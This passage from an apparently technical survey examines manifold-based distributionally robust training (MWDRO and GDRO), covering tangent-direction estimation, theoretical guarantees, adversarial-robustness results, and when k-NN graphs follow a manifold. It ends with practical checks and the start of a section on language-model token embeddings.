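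For a small radius the result has a simple form. Let $s_i$ be the slope of the loss at $p_i$ in the steepest direction along the manifold. Moving a distance $r$ in that direction changes the bracket by about $s_i r - \nu r^2$, which is largest at $r = s_i/2\nu$ and adds $s_i^2/4\nu$. Choosing the best $\nu$ then gives

$$\text{worst-case loss} \;\approx\; \text{average loss} + \delta\,\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i s_i^2}\, .$$

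In an ordinary Wasserstein ball, $s_i$ would be the slope over all of pixel space. Suppose the loss has a slope of 3 along the manifold and 4 perpendicular to it at every point. With $\delta = 0.1$, MWDRO adds 0.3 to the average loss and ordinary Wasserstein DRO adds 0.5. Ignoring the perpendicular slope makes MWDRO less pessimistic, but it also leaves the objective with no protection against changes that push an image off the manifold.

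### Finding the tangent directions with an encoder

To move an image along the manifold $M$, the algorithm needs the directions tangent to $M$. No formula for $M$ exists, so Huang and Ding estimate these directions from the Jacobian $J_g(x)$ of an encoder $g$, the matrix of derivatives of each embedding coordinate with respect to each pixel. Its singular value decomposition gives perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in pixel space. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the rate at which the embedding changes when the image moves along $v_i$.

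Two training terms are meant to line up the largest singular values with the manifold. Contrastive learning makes two altered copies $x'$ and $x''$ of each image, for instance by cropping or rotating it, and minimises

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(g(x'),g(x''))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{z}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(g(x'),g(z))/\tau\big)},$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, $\tau$ is a constant and $z$ ranges over altered copies of images. The loss is low when copies of one image have similar embeddings and different images have dissimilar ones. The second term is $\lambda_1$ times $\|J_g(x)\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared singular values, which discourages the encoder from responding to any change in the pixels.

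Huang and Ding call this combination a game. The Jacobian penalty shrinks every $\sigma_i$, while the contrastive loss keeps the encoder sensitive to differences between images. If images differ by movement along the manifold, the directions in which the encoder stays sensitive should be tangent to it. The algorithm keeps directions with $\sigma_i \ge \tau_0$, where $\tau_0$ is a chosen threshold.

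These directions cover only part of the tangent space, as Huang and Ding acknowledge. A slightly rotated image is usually still realistic, so small rotations move it along the manifold, but contrastive learning teaches the encoder to ignore rotation. The worst case will therefore contain few rotations. The altered copies used in training may make up for that.

The encoder can reduce the printed loss just by shrinking its embeddings. Dividing every embedding by ten cuts the Jacobian penalty by a factor of 100 and leaves the contrastive loss unchanged, because a cosine does not depend on the embeddings' length. The two terms oppose each other only if something fixes that length. A fixed $\tau_0$ also becomes meaningless if the length can drift.

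As evidence, Huang and Ding report that for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the five largest singular values make up over 95 per cent of the total. Rescaling cannot explain this, because it leaves the shares unchanged. The encoder therefore responds to very few directions, but this percentage doesn't show that they are tangent to the manifold. To support that claim, Huang and Ding provide pictures of the directions, which look more like meaningful changes to the image than those from an ordinary network.

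### Climbing the loss along the manifold

MWDRO trains the encoder on the two terms alone for several epochs, then trains the whole classifier with the robust loss added. It searches for the worst new image for each training image as follows.

1. Start at the training image $q_0$, with a path length of $s_0 = 0$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and project it onto the directions kept from the Jacobian.
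3. Subtract $2\nu s_t$ times the unit vector that points away from $q_0$. Call the result $h_t$.
4. Move to $q_{t+1} = q_t + \alpha h_t$, set $s_{t+1} = s_t + \alpha\|h_t\|$, and go back to step 2 until the image stops changing.

The classifier then takes a gradient step on the loss at the new image, which keeps the old label.

The algorithm uses the path length $s_t$ in place of the geodesic distance back to the start, which would be hard to compute. A path on the manifold is never shorter than the geodesic between its ends, so if anything the algorithm overestimates the transport distance and stops a little early.

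Two minus signs in the paper look like misprints. The formula for step 3 subtracts a vector that points back to the start, which would push the image farther from the start. The training algorithm subtracts the contrastive and Jacobian terms, but the objective adds them.

Each step follows a straight line, so on a curved manifold the image drifts outwards. On a circle of radius 1, ten tangent steps of length 0.1 end about 5 per cent too far from the centre. A hundred steps of 0.01 cover the same total distance but end about 0.5 per cent too far out.

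Huang and Ding illustrate the method on points scattered around the curve $x_2 = -x_1^2$, with every point pushed straight up. Projecting a unit push onto the tangent at $(1,-1)$ gives $(-0.4, 0.8)$, so a step of 0.1 moves the point to $(0.96,-0.92)$, within 0.002 of the curve. Without the projection, the point moves to $(1,-0.9)$, 0.1 above the curve. In their plots, the points moved with the projection roughly follow the curve, while the others leave it.

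One version of the algorithm adjusts $\nu$ during training, rather than keeping it fixed, so that images move an average distance of $\delta$. Over 200 epochs, MWDRO took 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as ordinary Wasserstein DRO. With early stopping, it took about 1.1 times as long.

### What the guarantees cover

The theory assumes that the manifold is complete, meaning that every geodesic can be extended indefinitely, and that the loss is $\beta$-smooth, so that along any geodesic of length $r$ it differs from its linear approximation by at most $\beta r^2/2$. If $\nu > \beta$ and $\kappa = (\nu+\beta)/(\nu-\beta)$, the path length is at most $\sqrt\kappa\,(\sqrt\kappa+\sqrt{\kappa-1})^2$ times the geodesic distance to the true worst image. This factor is about 2.1 when $\nu = 17\beta$.

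Theorem 1 concerns the model $\hat\theta$ that minimises the approximate objective. Writing $\ell_s(\theta)$ for the exact average of the penalised worst-case losses, it shows that

$$\ell_s(\hat\theta) \;\le\; \kappa^2\big(\sqrt\kappa+\sqrt{\kappa-1}\big)^4\ \min_\theta\ \ell_s(\theta).$$

The factor is 5.1 at $\nu = 17\beta$ and about 880 at $\nu = 2\beta$. Even 5.1 is a loose bound. If the best possible value is 0.5, a factor of 5.1 allows a loss of 2.5, which is worse than the 2.3 from guessing among ten classes.

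Under the same assumptions, ordinary training has a far better guarantee. If the loss has slope $s$, its value at distance $r$ is at most $\ell + sr + \beta r^2/2$, so the worst case adds at most $s^2/(4\nu-2\beta)$ after subtracting the transport penalty. A smooth loss that never falls below zero satisfies $s^2 \le 2\beta\ell$, because a steeper slope would make the loss negative at some other point. The penalised worst-case loss is therefore at most $2\nu/(2\nu-\beta)$ times the ordinary loss. At $\nu = 17\beta$ this factor is 1.03, so the model with the lowest average training loss is within 3 per cent of the best worst-case value, and the theorem is strongest where the robust objective hardly differs from ERM.

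Its proof also assumes that $\ell - \nu d_g^2$ is concave along the whole manifold. This assumption fails on a closed loop like the teapot images, where the distance from the starting image rises until the opposite view and then falls. The proof works only if the worst images stay fairly close to their starting points.

Theorem 2 assumes that the estimated tangent directions kept from the Jacobian really are tangent to the manifold. If the loss also changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement in the embedding, the projected gradient differs from the true gradient along the manifold by at most $L\tau_0$.

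The proof works because the classifier's only input is the encoder's output. The gradient is a sum of terms, each proportional to some $\sigma_i$, and the projection drops only those with $\sigma_i < \tau_0$. The projected gradient therefore differs from the unprojected one by at most $L\tau_0$. If $\tau_0$ is small enough to make the theorem useful, the projection barely changes the gradient, and MWDRO is close to ordinary Wasserstein DRO with a specially trained encoder. The parabola example doesn't show this, because its upward push doesn't come from a loss computed through the encoder.

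### Results on clean, attacked and unbalanced data

Huang and Ding tested MWDRO on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and 2,405 breast ultrasound images. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean and attacked images. A PGD attack changes the pixels in repeated small steps that raise the loss, keeping the total change within a limit $\varepsilon$. AutoAttack combines several attacks. TRADES and PGD-AT train on attacked images, and Uni-DRO is a more recent Wasserstein method. MWDRO's radius $\delta$ equals $\varepsilon$ in every row for attacked images.

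| | Wasserstein DRO | TRADES | PGD-AT | Uni-DRO | MWDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 83.1 | 87.5 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | 39.4 | 45.4 | 44.8 | 47.7 | 48.3 |
| AutoAttack, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | 41.4 | 45.7 | 43.1 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 66.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 69.6 |
| PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 41.4 | 44.6 | 42.6 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| AutoAttack, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 20.4 | 44.7 | 40.3 | 44.9 | 47.5 |
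| Tiny-ImageNet, clean | 28.5 | 39.5 | 40.2 | – | 43.8 |
| PGD, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 8.4 | 14.8 | 15.3 | – | 17.6 |
| AutoAttack, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 6.1 | 11.2 | 12.4 | – | 13.5 |

MWDRO leads in every row, by a large margin over ordinary Wasserstein DRO. It also keeps more clean accuracy than the other robust methods, as expected from its smaller ambiguity set. Its accuracy still depends heavily on the radius $\delta$. On Tiny-ImageNet, halving $\delta$ to 0.005 raised clean accuracy from 43.8 to 55.4 per cent and lowered accuracy under PGD from 17.6 to 15.2 per cent. These comparisons omit ordinary training, so it is unclear how much clean accuracy MWDRO loses relative to it.

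The smaller leads are less certain. Huang and Ding ran everything five times but don't report how much the results varied. In a second set of runs with early stopping, MWDRO's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD was 52.3 instead of 48.3, and on Tiny-ImageNet Uni-DRO did slightly better than MWDRO under PGD (14.9 against 14.8). Some figures are also hard to believe. In the early-stopping results for CIFAR-100, PGD-AT scores 41.5 on clean images and 43.9 on attacked ones. Several methods also score higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, though AutoAttack should reduce accuracy at least about as much at the same limit.

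The shifted data were images with added Gaussian noise. Huang and Ding's plots show MWDRO staying more accurate on these images than ordinary training, Wasserstein DRO, KL-DRO and randomised smoothing, especially when the noise is strong. But MWDRO's manifold-based ambiguity set may leave out nearly all of this noise. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so if the encoder responds to five directions, only about 0.2 per cent of the noise's squared length lies in them. The Jacobian penalty is a more likely explanation for the accuracy, since it reduces the encoder's response to pixel changes of every kind.

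In an ablation that kept the contrastive and Jacobian terms but removed the worst-case search, accuracy under PGD was 43.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, 24.7 on CIFAR-100 and 7.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. The full method, MWDRO, scored 48.3, 46.4 and 15.5. The search clearly matters, but on CIFAR-10 the encoder terms alone beat ordinary Wasserstein DRO, which scored 39.4. The ablation did not test the encoder terms with a search that omits the projection. If that version scored as well as MWDRO, the tangent directions would account for none of the gain.

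For unbalanced data, Huang and Ding added MWDRO to ordinary reweighting of rare classes. When the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, adding MWDRO raised accuracy from 70.5 to 74.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 34.0 to 46.7 per cent on CIFAR-100. DRO-LT, an earlier method for such data, scored 73.7 and 45.4 per cent. At a ratio of ten, DRO-LT scored slightly higher than reweighting with MWDRO on both datasets.

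### Tangent directions compared with a neighbour graph

A k-NN graph requires a distance, a value of $k$ and a sample dense enough for near neighbours to be similar. It works for any data with a distance, including the amino-acid chains on which Liu and colleagues tested GDRO. The tangent method requires a differentiable encoder, inputs that can change by small amounts, and ways of altering an image without changing its label. One amino acid cannot be changed gradually into another, so MWDRO could not be applied directly to those chains.

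The two methods also cover different shifts. GDRO can change the proportions of groups drastically, while MWDRO keeps each training image's share of the weight and moves the image a short way. With $\delta = 0.03$, the average squared distance cannot exceed 0.0009, so less than 0.1 per cent of the mass could travel a distance of 1. Protecting a small group from a change in proportions would need a much larger radius, which is probably why the experiment on rare classes also relied on reweighting. Unlike GDRO, MWDRO can reach images between and beyond the training points. Huang and Ding count this flexibility among the advantages of their continuous manifold over a graph, but they did not include GDRO among their baselines.

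A wrong edge and a wrong tangent direction cause different problems. Suppose two strands of data run parallel, 0.5 apart, and the points along each strand are 0.6 apart. A point's nearest neighbour may then be on the other strand, and weight can move between the strands along that one edge. GDRO may end up with implausible proportions, but it still trains only on real inputs with their own recorded labels.

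On the same strands, if a tangent direction is wrong by 10 degrees, an image is 0.17 off its strand after moving a distance of 1 and reaches the other strand after 2.9. Between the strands, MWDRO trains on inputs that don't occur. On the other strand, it may train on a realistic image with the wrong label, because the image keeps its original label. The damage is small if the radius is small. Labels can be wrong even with perfect tangent directions, since a path along the manifold can lead from one class to another.

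A missing edge in the nearest-neighbour graph may cut off a group of examples, whose total weight then cannot change. When new points are allowed, the worst case leaves out any kind of variation the encoder ignores, for every image and however large the radius.

Real data also have boundaries that a complete manifold does not. A photograph cannot be darker than black, and a turntable with a stop can turn only so far. Moving an image along tangent directions can take it past the last data point, where a graph would end. If the points on Huang and Ding's parabola were pushed down instead of up, they would slide past the end of the sampled curve, and only the transport penalty would stop them.

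## When a neighbour graph follows a manifold and when it does not

GDRO moves weight along the edges of a k-NN graph, on the assumption that the edges stay close to the surface the data lie on. To study when this holds, some mathematicians compare the length of the shortest path through a graph with the geodesic distance between its ends. Others compare transport distances on a graph with the Wasserstein distance on the underlying space, a comparison more relevant to GDRO. These two distances can differ even on a very simple graph.

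### How accurate graph paths are

*A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, 2000) introduced Isomap, a method for flattening curved data. Isomap joins nearby points into a graph, gives each edge its straight-line length, and estimates the geodesic distance between two points as the length of the shortest path between them. It then computes a flat, low-dimensional arrangement of the points that approximately preserves those estimates.

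Bernstein and colleagues proved that the estimates work under certain conditions. Arias-Castro and Chau (2020), in *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning*, restate their result for graphs that join all points within a radius $r$. Let $h$ be the size of the largest gap in the sample, i.e. the furthest that any place on the manifold is from a data point. If $h/r$ is small enough, then for every pair of points

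$$\left(1 - C\,\tfrac{h}{r}\right) d_G \;\le\; d_M \;\le\; \left(1 + C\,r^2\right) d_G ,$$

where $d_G$ is the graph distance, $d_M$ is the geodesic distance and $C$ depends on the manifold. The original proof required the manifold to be geodesically convex. Later work needs only a limit on how sharply its shortest paths bend.

The right-hand side allows for paths that are too short because their edges are straight while the manifold curves. On a circle of radius 1, an edge of length 1 is 4.5 per cent shorter than the arc it spans, and an edge of length 0.5 is 1.1 per cent shorter. The left-hand side allows for paths that are too long because they zigzag between the available points. A larger $r$ reduces the zigzagging but increases the shortening. The best compromise is to make $r$ proportional to $h^{1/3}$, which gives a relative error proportional to $h^{2/3}$.

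In $d$ dimensions the gap $h$ shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/d}$ for a random sample of size $n$. Halving the error therefore takes about 8 times as much data in two dimensions and 33,000 times as much in ten. Arias-Castro and Chau prove that measuring distances on a mesh fitted to the points can achieve an error proportional to $h^2$, and that no method can do better. But they describe the mesh in their proof as computationally infeasible.

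The Isomap paper gives conditions for a neighbour graph to follow a manifold. The conditions involve the manifold's tightest curve, its volume, the density of points, and the branch separation, which is how close two separate parts of the manifold come to each other. The radius within which points are joined must be smaller than the branch separation, or edges will connect separate parts. Capel's lecture slides, *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction (a.k.a. Manifold Learning)*, reproduce these conditions.

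For a two-dimensional patch of area 1 that never bends more tightly than a circle of radius 1, the conditions require a joining radius of at most 0.99 and about 25,000 points to keep errors within 10 per cent in either direction with 95 per cent confidence. For a ten-dimensional patch of volume 1, the same formula gives more than $10^{20}$ points. No dataset is close to that size, though fewer points may be enough because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

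The conditions for k-NN graphs tie $k$ to the density of points, so at a fixed tolerance $k$ has to grow in proportion to $n$. In the two-dimensional example, they require $k$ to be at least 45. If $k$ is fixed, adding data may not remove the error in path lengths. In a square grid on the unit square, where each point has edges to its four nearest neighbours, the shortest path between opposite corners has length 2 instead of 1.41, however fine the grid is. Using eight neighbours reduces the worst error from 41 per cent to 8 per cent, but a finer grid does not reduce it further.

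Alamgir and von Luxburg (2012), in *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs*, prove convergence under a weaker condition. If the edges are weighted by their straight-line lengths, $k$ only has to grow slightly faster than $\log n$, while $k/n$ goes to zero. They add that a graph with $k$ below $\log n$ is not connected. These conditions concern growth rates, so they don't settle any particular case, but Liu and colleagues used $k = 5$ for 10,000 points, where $\log n$ is 9.2.

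### Paths that prefer sparse regions

Many k-NN graphs have no edge lengths, and the distance between two points is then the number of hops. Alamgir and von Luxburg show that this introduces a bias that doesn't disappear with more data. Where the density of points is $p$, the $k$ nearest neighbours lie within about

$$\left(\frac{k}{n\,\eta_d\,p}\right)^{1/d},$$

where $\eta_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Hops are short where data are dense and long where they are sparse. After rescaling, the number of hops between two points converges to the smallest possible value of

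$$\int p^{1/d}\, ds$$

over all paths between them. With two dimensions and one region 100 times as dense as another, a hop in the sparse region covers ten times the distance. The "shortest" path will accept a detour of nearly ten times the length to avoid the dense region. This is usually the opposite of what a user wants, since points in the same dense cluster should count as close.

They demonstrate this with 2,000 points in two dense squares surrounded by a sparse region. With an unweighted graph and $k = 10$, Isomap stretched the squares and compressed everything else until the points were almost evenly spread. The exponent $1/d$ makes the bias weaker in higher dimensions. The same 100-fold difference in density changes the length of a hop by a factor of 1.6 in ten dimensions and 1.1 in fifty.

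The theorem is about paths, but GDRO has a similar bias if all its edges have weight 1. Moving probability across a long edge then adds no more to the transport distance than moving it across a short one, so the worst-case distribution can move probability further in sparse regions, such as a large region over which a minority is thinly spread. Edge weights that fall with the square of the distance would counteract this, as in the grid scheme that GDRO's flow comes from.

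### Transport distances on a graph

Gigli and Maas (2012) proved the first convergence result for the kind of transport distance GDRO uses, in *Gromov-Hausdorff convergence of discrete transportation metrics*. Their graph is a regular grid on a torus, which in two dimensions is a square with its opposite edges glued together. As the grid gets finer, the graph's transport distance, suitably rescaled, converges to the ordinary Wasserstein distance with squared costs. The convergence is in the Gromov–Hausdorff sense, which means that weightings on the grid can be matched with distributions on the torus so that all the distances nearly agree.

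Each point on this grid has edges only to its nearest neighbours along the axes, so in two dimensions it is the four-neighbour grid whose diagonal paths are 41 per cent too long. The transport distance is still right because mass can split between the axes. Mass moving diagonally at speed $v$ flows at $v/\sqrt2$ along each axis, and the energy adds the squares of these speeds, which gives the correct $v^2$. Path length instead adds the distances travelled along each axis. So the theorems about paths are not quite the right test for GDRO, and a small fixed $k$ does not by itself make its transport distance wrong.

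Real data do not lie on a grid. García Trillos (2017), in *Gromov-Hausdorff limit of Wasserstein spaces on point clouds*, allows irregular points, provided they are spread evenly over the torus, and joins those within a radius $\varepsilon$. The transport distance again converges to the Wasserstein distance if $\varepsilon$ shrinks slowly enough as the sample grows, which typically means that the number of neighbours per point grows without limit. The theorem covers only the flat torus with a uniform distribution, though he expects the result to extend to other manifolds and to uneven densities.

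*Scaling limits of discrete optimal transport* (Gladbach, Kopfer and Maas, 2018) studies the case where the number of neighbours does not grow. It divides a convex region into cells and lets mass flow between adjacent cells. In the limit, the discrete distance is at most the Wasserstein distance and can be smaller. Its simplest example of a smaller distance is a line divided into alternating short and long cells.

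On this line, the limiting distance is too short. Suppose the short cells take up 10 per cent of the line and the average density is 1. If the density is 5.5 in the short cells and 0.5 in the long ones, the average is still 1, because $0.1 \times 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1$. But the cross-section for flow between two adjacent cells depends on the plain average of their densities, which is now 3, so the same flow takes a third of the energy. When the cells are tiny, shifting mass between neighbours to create this pattern adds almost nothing to the distance. The limiting distance is therefore at most 58 per cent of the true one.

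Gladbach and colleagues prove that convergence holds if the rule for averaging densities suits the mesh and the mesh is asymptotically isotropic, which roughly means that each cell's links to its neighbours are balanced across directions. For smooth averaging rules, they show that the isotropy condition is essentially necessary. There is no reason to expect a k-NN graph on random points to satisfy this condition, although the theorem does not directly apply to k-NN graphs because they are not among the meshes it covers.

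None of the three results covers upwind interpolation, the rule GDRO uses. Gigli and Maas use the logarithmic mean of the two densities, and the other two papers also require a symmetric rule, but the upwind rule is asymmetric. The upwind rule also has the problem with alternating cells. With a density of 2.5 in the short cells and 0.83 in the long ones, the same calculation gives 80 per cent of the correct energy. The error is smaller than with the average, but it doesn't vanish as the cells shrink.

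It is unclear how much this matters for GDRO. In the counterexample of Gladbach and colleagues, heat still spreads through the mesh correctly in the limit, even though the transport distance is wrong. GDRO runs a flow and never computes the distance, so its weights could still be reasonable on a graph where the theory of its ambiguity set fails. There is still no proof that the ball of weightings around the training data approximates a Wasserstein ball on the manifold.

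### How far away the nearest neighbours are

All the convergence results require neighbours to be close together, and how close they are depends mostly on the intrinsic dimension $d$. If $n$ points are spread evenly over a region of volume 1, the distance to the $k$-th neighbour scales as $(k/n)^{1/d}$. The table assumes a million points and $k = 10$. The third column gives this distance with the ball-volume constant $\eta_d$ included, and the last column divides it by the typical (root-mean-square) distance between two random points in a unit cube.

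| Intrinsic dimension | $(k/n)^{1/d}$ | Radius with the constant | Share of the typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 50 | 0.79 | 1.43 | 50% |

In fifty dimensions, the tenth-nearest of a million points is about half as far away as a point picked at random, or somewhat farther, since a ball that large extends outside the cube. Collecting more data helps very little. Even in ten dimensions, reducing the distance to the tenth-nearest point to 0.1 would take about 40 billion points.

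This calculation does not depend on the number of pixels or embedding coordinates. A million pictures of the teapot on its turntable would have extremely close neighbours, even with thousands of pixels each. But if the data have fifty degrees of freedom, each edge spans a large part of the data, so letting weight move only between neighbours restricts the worst case much less than it seems to.

A neighbour graph that doesn't follow a manifold may still be useful. In their main regression, Liu and colleagues use 10,000 points with ten input features and no obvious low-dimensional structure. If the points were spread evenly, a point's fifth-nearest neighbour would be about a third as far away as a typical point. GDRO still did well. It doesn't need edges that trace geodesics accurately, as long as a point's neighbours belong to its own group much more often than by chance. This requirement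 is weaker than the manifold assumption, and the convergence theorems don't cover it.

### How graph failures change the ambiguity set

A shortcut is an edge between two points that are close in space but far apart along the manifold. The standard example is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, added a little noise to 1,000 points on a Swiss roll and ran Isomap with a joining radius that had worked on the clean data. The noise pushed some points close enough to the next layer to create shortcuts, and the flattened sheet came out badly folded. They point out that even one shortcut can change many of the estimated distances.

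In their published reply, Tenenbaum and colleagues agreed that shortcuts caused the failure but attributed them to too large a radius. The failed run used a radius of 5, while values between 4.3 and 4.6 worked with the same noise. If noise moves each point by at most $c$, the largest safe radius falls by $2c$, since two points can each move $c$ towards each other. With 1,000 points on the roll, they could find a working radius if the standard deviation of the noise was below about 12 per cent of the gap between layers. With 2,000 points, the limit was as high as 20 per cent.

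One shortcut should do less damage in GDRO than in Isomap. In Isomap, every shortest path between the two layers can use it. In GDRO, it is harder to send all the probability through one edge, because the energy rises with the square of the flow. If the roll has 2,000 points of equal weight, and the losses at the two ends of a shortcut differ by 1, the shortcut initially carries only 1/2,000 of the total weight per unit of time. But many shortcuts together let weight jump between unrelated regions, and the worst case again includes the scattered reweightings that the graph was meant to exclude. The poor results of Liu and colleagues with $k = 100$ are consistent with this.

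Shrinking the neighbourhood removes shortcuts but may break the graph into disconnected pieces. No weight can then flow between the pieces, so the ambiguity set excludes every distribution that changes their relative weights. Isomap usually handles this by deleting the points outside the largest piece. In robust training that would be a serious mistake, because the deleted points may be the minority the method should protect. It is safer to connect each pair of pieces that should exchange weight, starting with the shortest edge between them. Several edges are better than one, because weight crosses a single edge slowly and piles up near it.

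Hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others, also distort the set. In a union graph with $k = 10$, an ordinary point might have 12 links and a hub 240. Since a point's initial gain in weight is proportional to its number of links, a mislabelled hub would gain weight 20 times as fast as an ordinary mislabelled point with the same gap in loss to its neighbours. A hub with a lower loss than its neighbours would shed weight equally fast, and if the gap is 1, an Euler step above about 0.004 would make its weight negative. A mutual graph avoids such hubs but is more likely to split into disconnected pieces.

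The Isomap paper warns that a fixed $k$ can mislead when the dimension varies across the data. Suppose two regions each have volume 1 and contain 10,000 points, but the first is one-dimensional and the second is ten-dimensional. With $k = 10$, the tenth neighbour is about 0.0005 away in the first region and 0.46 away in the second. If all edges have the same weight, probability can travel roughly 900 times as far in the second region in a given flow time. The worst case is then very local in the first region and nearly unrestricted in the second. A fixed joining radius does not solve this, because any radius large enough to connect the second region joins each point in the first to nearly all the others.

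At a singular point, the data do not look like a flat surface even up close. Where two curves cross, for example, there is no single tangent direction, and points near the crossing have neighbours on both curves. Weight can move from one curve to the other there, even if the two represent different classes. This isn't always harmful. In the regression with the misleading feature, such a crossing probably let GDRO move weight into the minority. A crossing is a bigger problem for MWDRO, which moves images along tangent directions, because those directions are ambiguous there.

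Noise that pushes inputs off the manifold often damages a k-NN graph less than one might expect. Suppose each of a small photograph's 3,072 pixel values has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.03. This adds about 5.5 to the squared distance between any two photographs, but the increase varies by only about 0.14 from pair to pair. The k-NN rule depends only on the order of the distances, so the shared increase has no effect and most of the clearly closer photographs remain closer. With the same noise, a graph that joins photographs within a fixed radius would lose nearly all its edges if that radius were below 2.3.

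This may partly explain why Isomap worked on noisy faces. According to the reply to Balasubramanian and Schwartz, Isomap reliably recovered their structure when the noise in each pixel was up to 70 per cent of that pixel's ordinary variation. Noise that affects many pixels together, such as a shadow or a change of camera, doesn't average out and can easily change which images are neighbours. In either case, the noise affects only which reweightings GDRO can reach.

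### Estimating the dimension of images

The distances to a point's neighbours contain an estimate of the intrinsic dimension. In a small region of even density, the number of points within distance $r$ grows like $r^d$. Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the distances from a point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, in order. Given $r_k$, the closer neighbours are spread evenly over the ball of that radius, so the average of $\log(r_k/r_j)$ should be $1/d$. The maximum-likelihood estimator inverts this:

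$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \log\frac{r_k}{r_j}\right]^{-1}.$$

For neighbours at distances of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1, the average logarithm is 0.1 and the estimate is 10. An estimate from a single point is very unreliable with so few neighbours, so users average over many points, preferably by taking the mean of $1/\hat d$ and then inverting it.

The estimate depends on scale. If the pixel noise described above adds 5.5 to each of those squared distances, the estimate rises from 10 to about 75, although the underlying pictures still have ten degrees of freedom. A larger neighbourhood would reduce the influence of the noise but would include more of the manifold's curvature. High-dimensional estimates also tend to be too low, because large neighbourhoods reach the edge of the data. An estimate is therefore more convincing if it stays about the same over a range of $k$.

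Isomap estimates dimension by flattening the data into one dimension, then two, and so on, and recording how much of the variation in graph distances each version fails to reproduce. The estimate is the number of dimensions at which this residual variance stops falling sharply. On 64 by 64 pixel images of a face, Tenenbaum and colleagues found three dimensions, which matched the two angles of the pose and the direction of the light. Principal component analysis tended to overestimate the dimension, because a curved surface spans more straight directions than it has degrees of freedom.

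Their other image data were less tidy. Isomap recovered the variation in finger extension and wrist rotation in photographs of a real hand. They described the handwritten twos as having no clear manifold geometry, though the coordinates still corresponded to visible features such as the loop at the bottom. In all three datasets, a straight line through the flattened coordinates produced a natural-looking sequence of images, which is good evidence that the graph followed a meaningful surface.

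These are favourable cases, though, because each dataset showed one kind of object, and the faces were synthetic, with three degrees of freedom chosen in advance. A collection of everyday photographs has many kinds of objects, backgrounds and lighting, so the low dimension of the faces is little evidence of its dimension. Huang and Ding (2025) found that five singular values account for over 95 per cent of their encoder's response, but an encoder can be insensitive to most of the ways in which its inputs vary, so this doesn't estimate the photographs' dimension either.

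Images in a mixed collection more plausibly lie on several separate manifolds, for instance one per class, than on a single surface. Under this union-of-manifolds hypothesis, the manifolds may have different dimensions. To test it, one can estimate the dimension of each class, using the same number of images and the same $k$, and check whether the estimates differ more between classes than between random subsets of one class. One can also check whether the gaps between classes persist as the sample grows, because gaps caused by sparse sampling will close.

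If the hypothesis is true, an accurate graph should split into separate pieces, and GDRO cannot move weight between them. The more accurate the graph, the fewer shifts between classes the ambiguity set contains. To protect against a change in class proportions, a user then has to add edges that do not follow any manifold, or let the class weights vary separately, as group DRO does. The hypothesis also supports varying the number of neighbours, as the adaptive k-NN graph of 2026 does, because one $k$ is unlikely to suit classes of very different dimension.

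### Checks to run before training

Most of these failures are visible in the graph, so a user can check for them before fitting any robust model. The thresholds below are rules of thumb.

1. Count the connected components and list how many members of each known group fall in each. If a group that needs protection has its own component, raise $k$ or add edges to the rest of the data. Deleting small components to tidy up the graph defeats the purpose.

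2. Build the graph for several neighbourhood sizes. The reply by Tenenbaum and colleagues plots the share of points outside the largest component and the residual variance against the joining radius. On the noisy Swiss roll, radii from 3.5 to 4.6 kept the residual variance at or below 0.01, while a radius of 5 raised it to 0.25. A wide stable range is reassuring, but this check works best if the data really can be flattened.

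3. Look for shortcuts by removing the longest one per cent of edges and recomputing path lengths between random pairs of points. If many paths become much longer, inspect the removed edges. Some may be genuine bridges to a small group, so looking at the actual examples is better than deleting the edges automatically.

4. Compare the largest number of links at any point with $k$. If a few points have ten or more times as many links as the typical point, try a mutual graph or cap the number of links, then count the components again.

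5. Estimate the intrinsic dimension at two or three values of $k$, for each class as well as overall, and divide the distance to the $k$-th neighbour by the typical distance between random points. If the ratio is above a half, calling the neighbours "local" is hard to justify.

6. If some examples have group labels, measure how often a point's neighbours share its group and compare this with the group's share of the data. A 5 per cent minority whose neighbours are 6 per cent minority will get almost no benefit from the graph. This check also helps to choose between raw features and embeddings.

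7. Run the flow on artificial losses. Set the loss to 1 on a known group and 0 elsewhere, use the planned flow time $T$, and record how much weight the group gains. Then repeat with the same number of points chosen at random. Random points usually gain faster at first, because almost all their neighbours have a lower loss, so the comparison has to be at the value of $T$ that training will use. If the random points still gain more than the group, the graph favours scattered errors over the group, and a different distance, $k$ or $T$ is worth trying before any training begins.

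## Language-model embeddings as a test of the assumption

The checks in the previous section mostly assume that a manifold exists and measure how well a graph follows it. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, NeurIPS 2025) treats the manifold itself as a null hypothesis and tests it on the first layer of language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its first layer looks up a stored vector for each one. GPT-2, for example, has 50,257 tokens, each with a vector of 768 numbers. The paper concludes that the token vectors of the models it tested do not lie on a manifold.

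### Three null hypotheses

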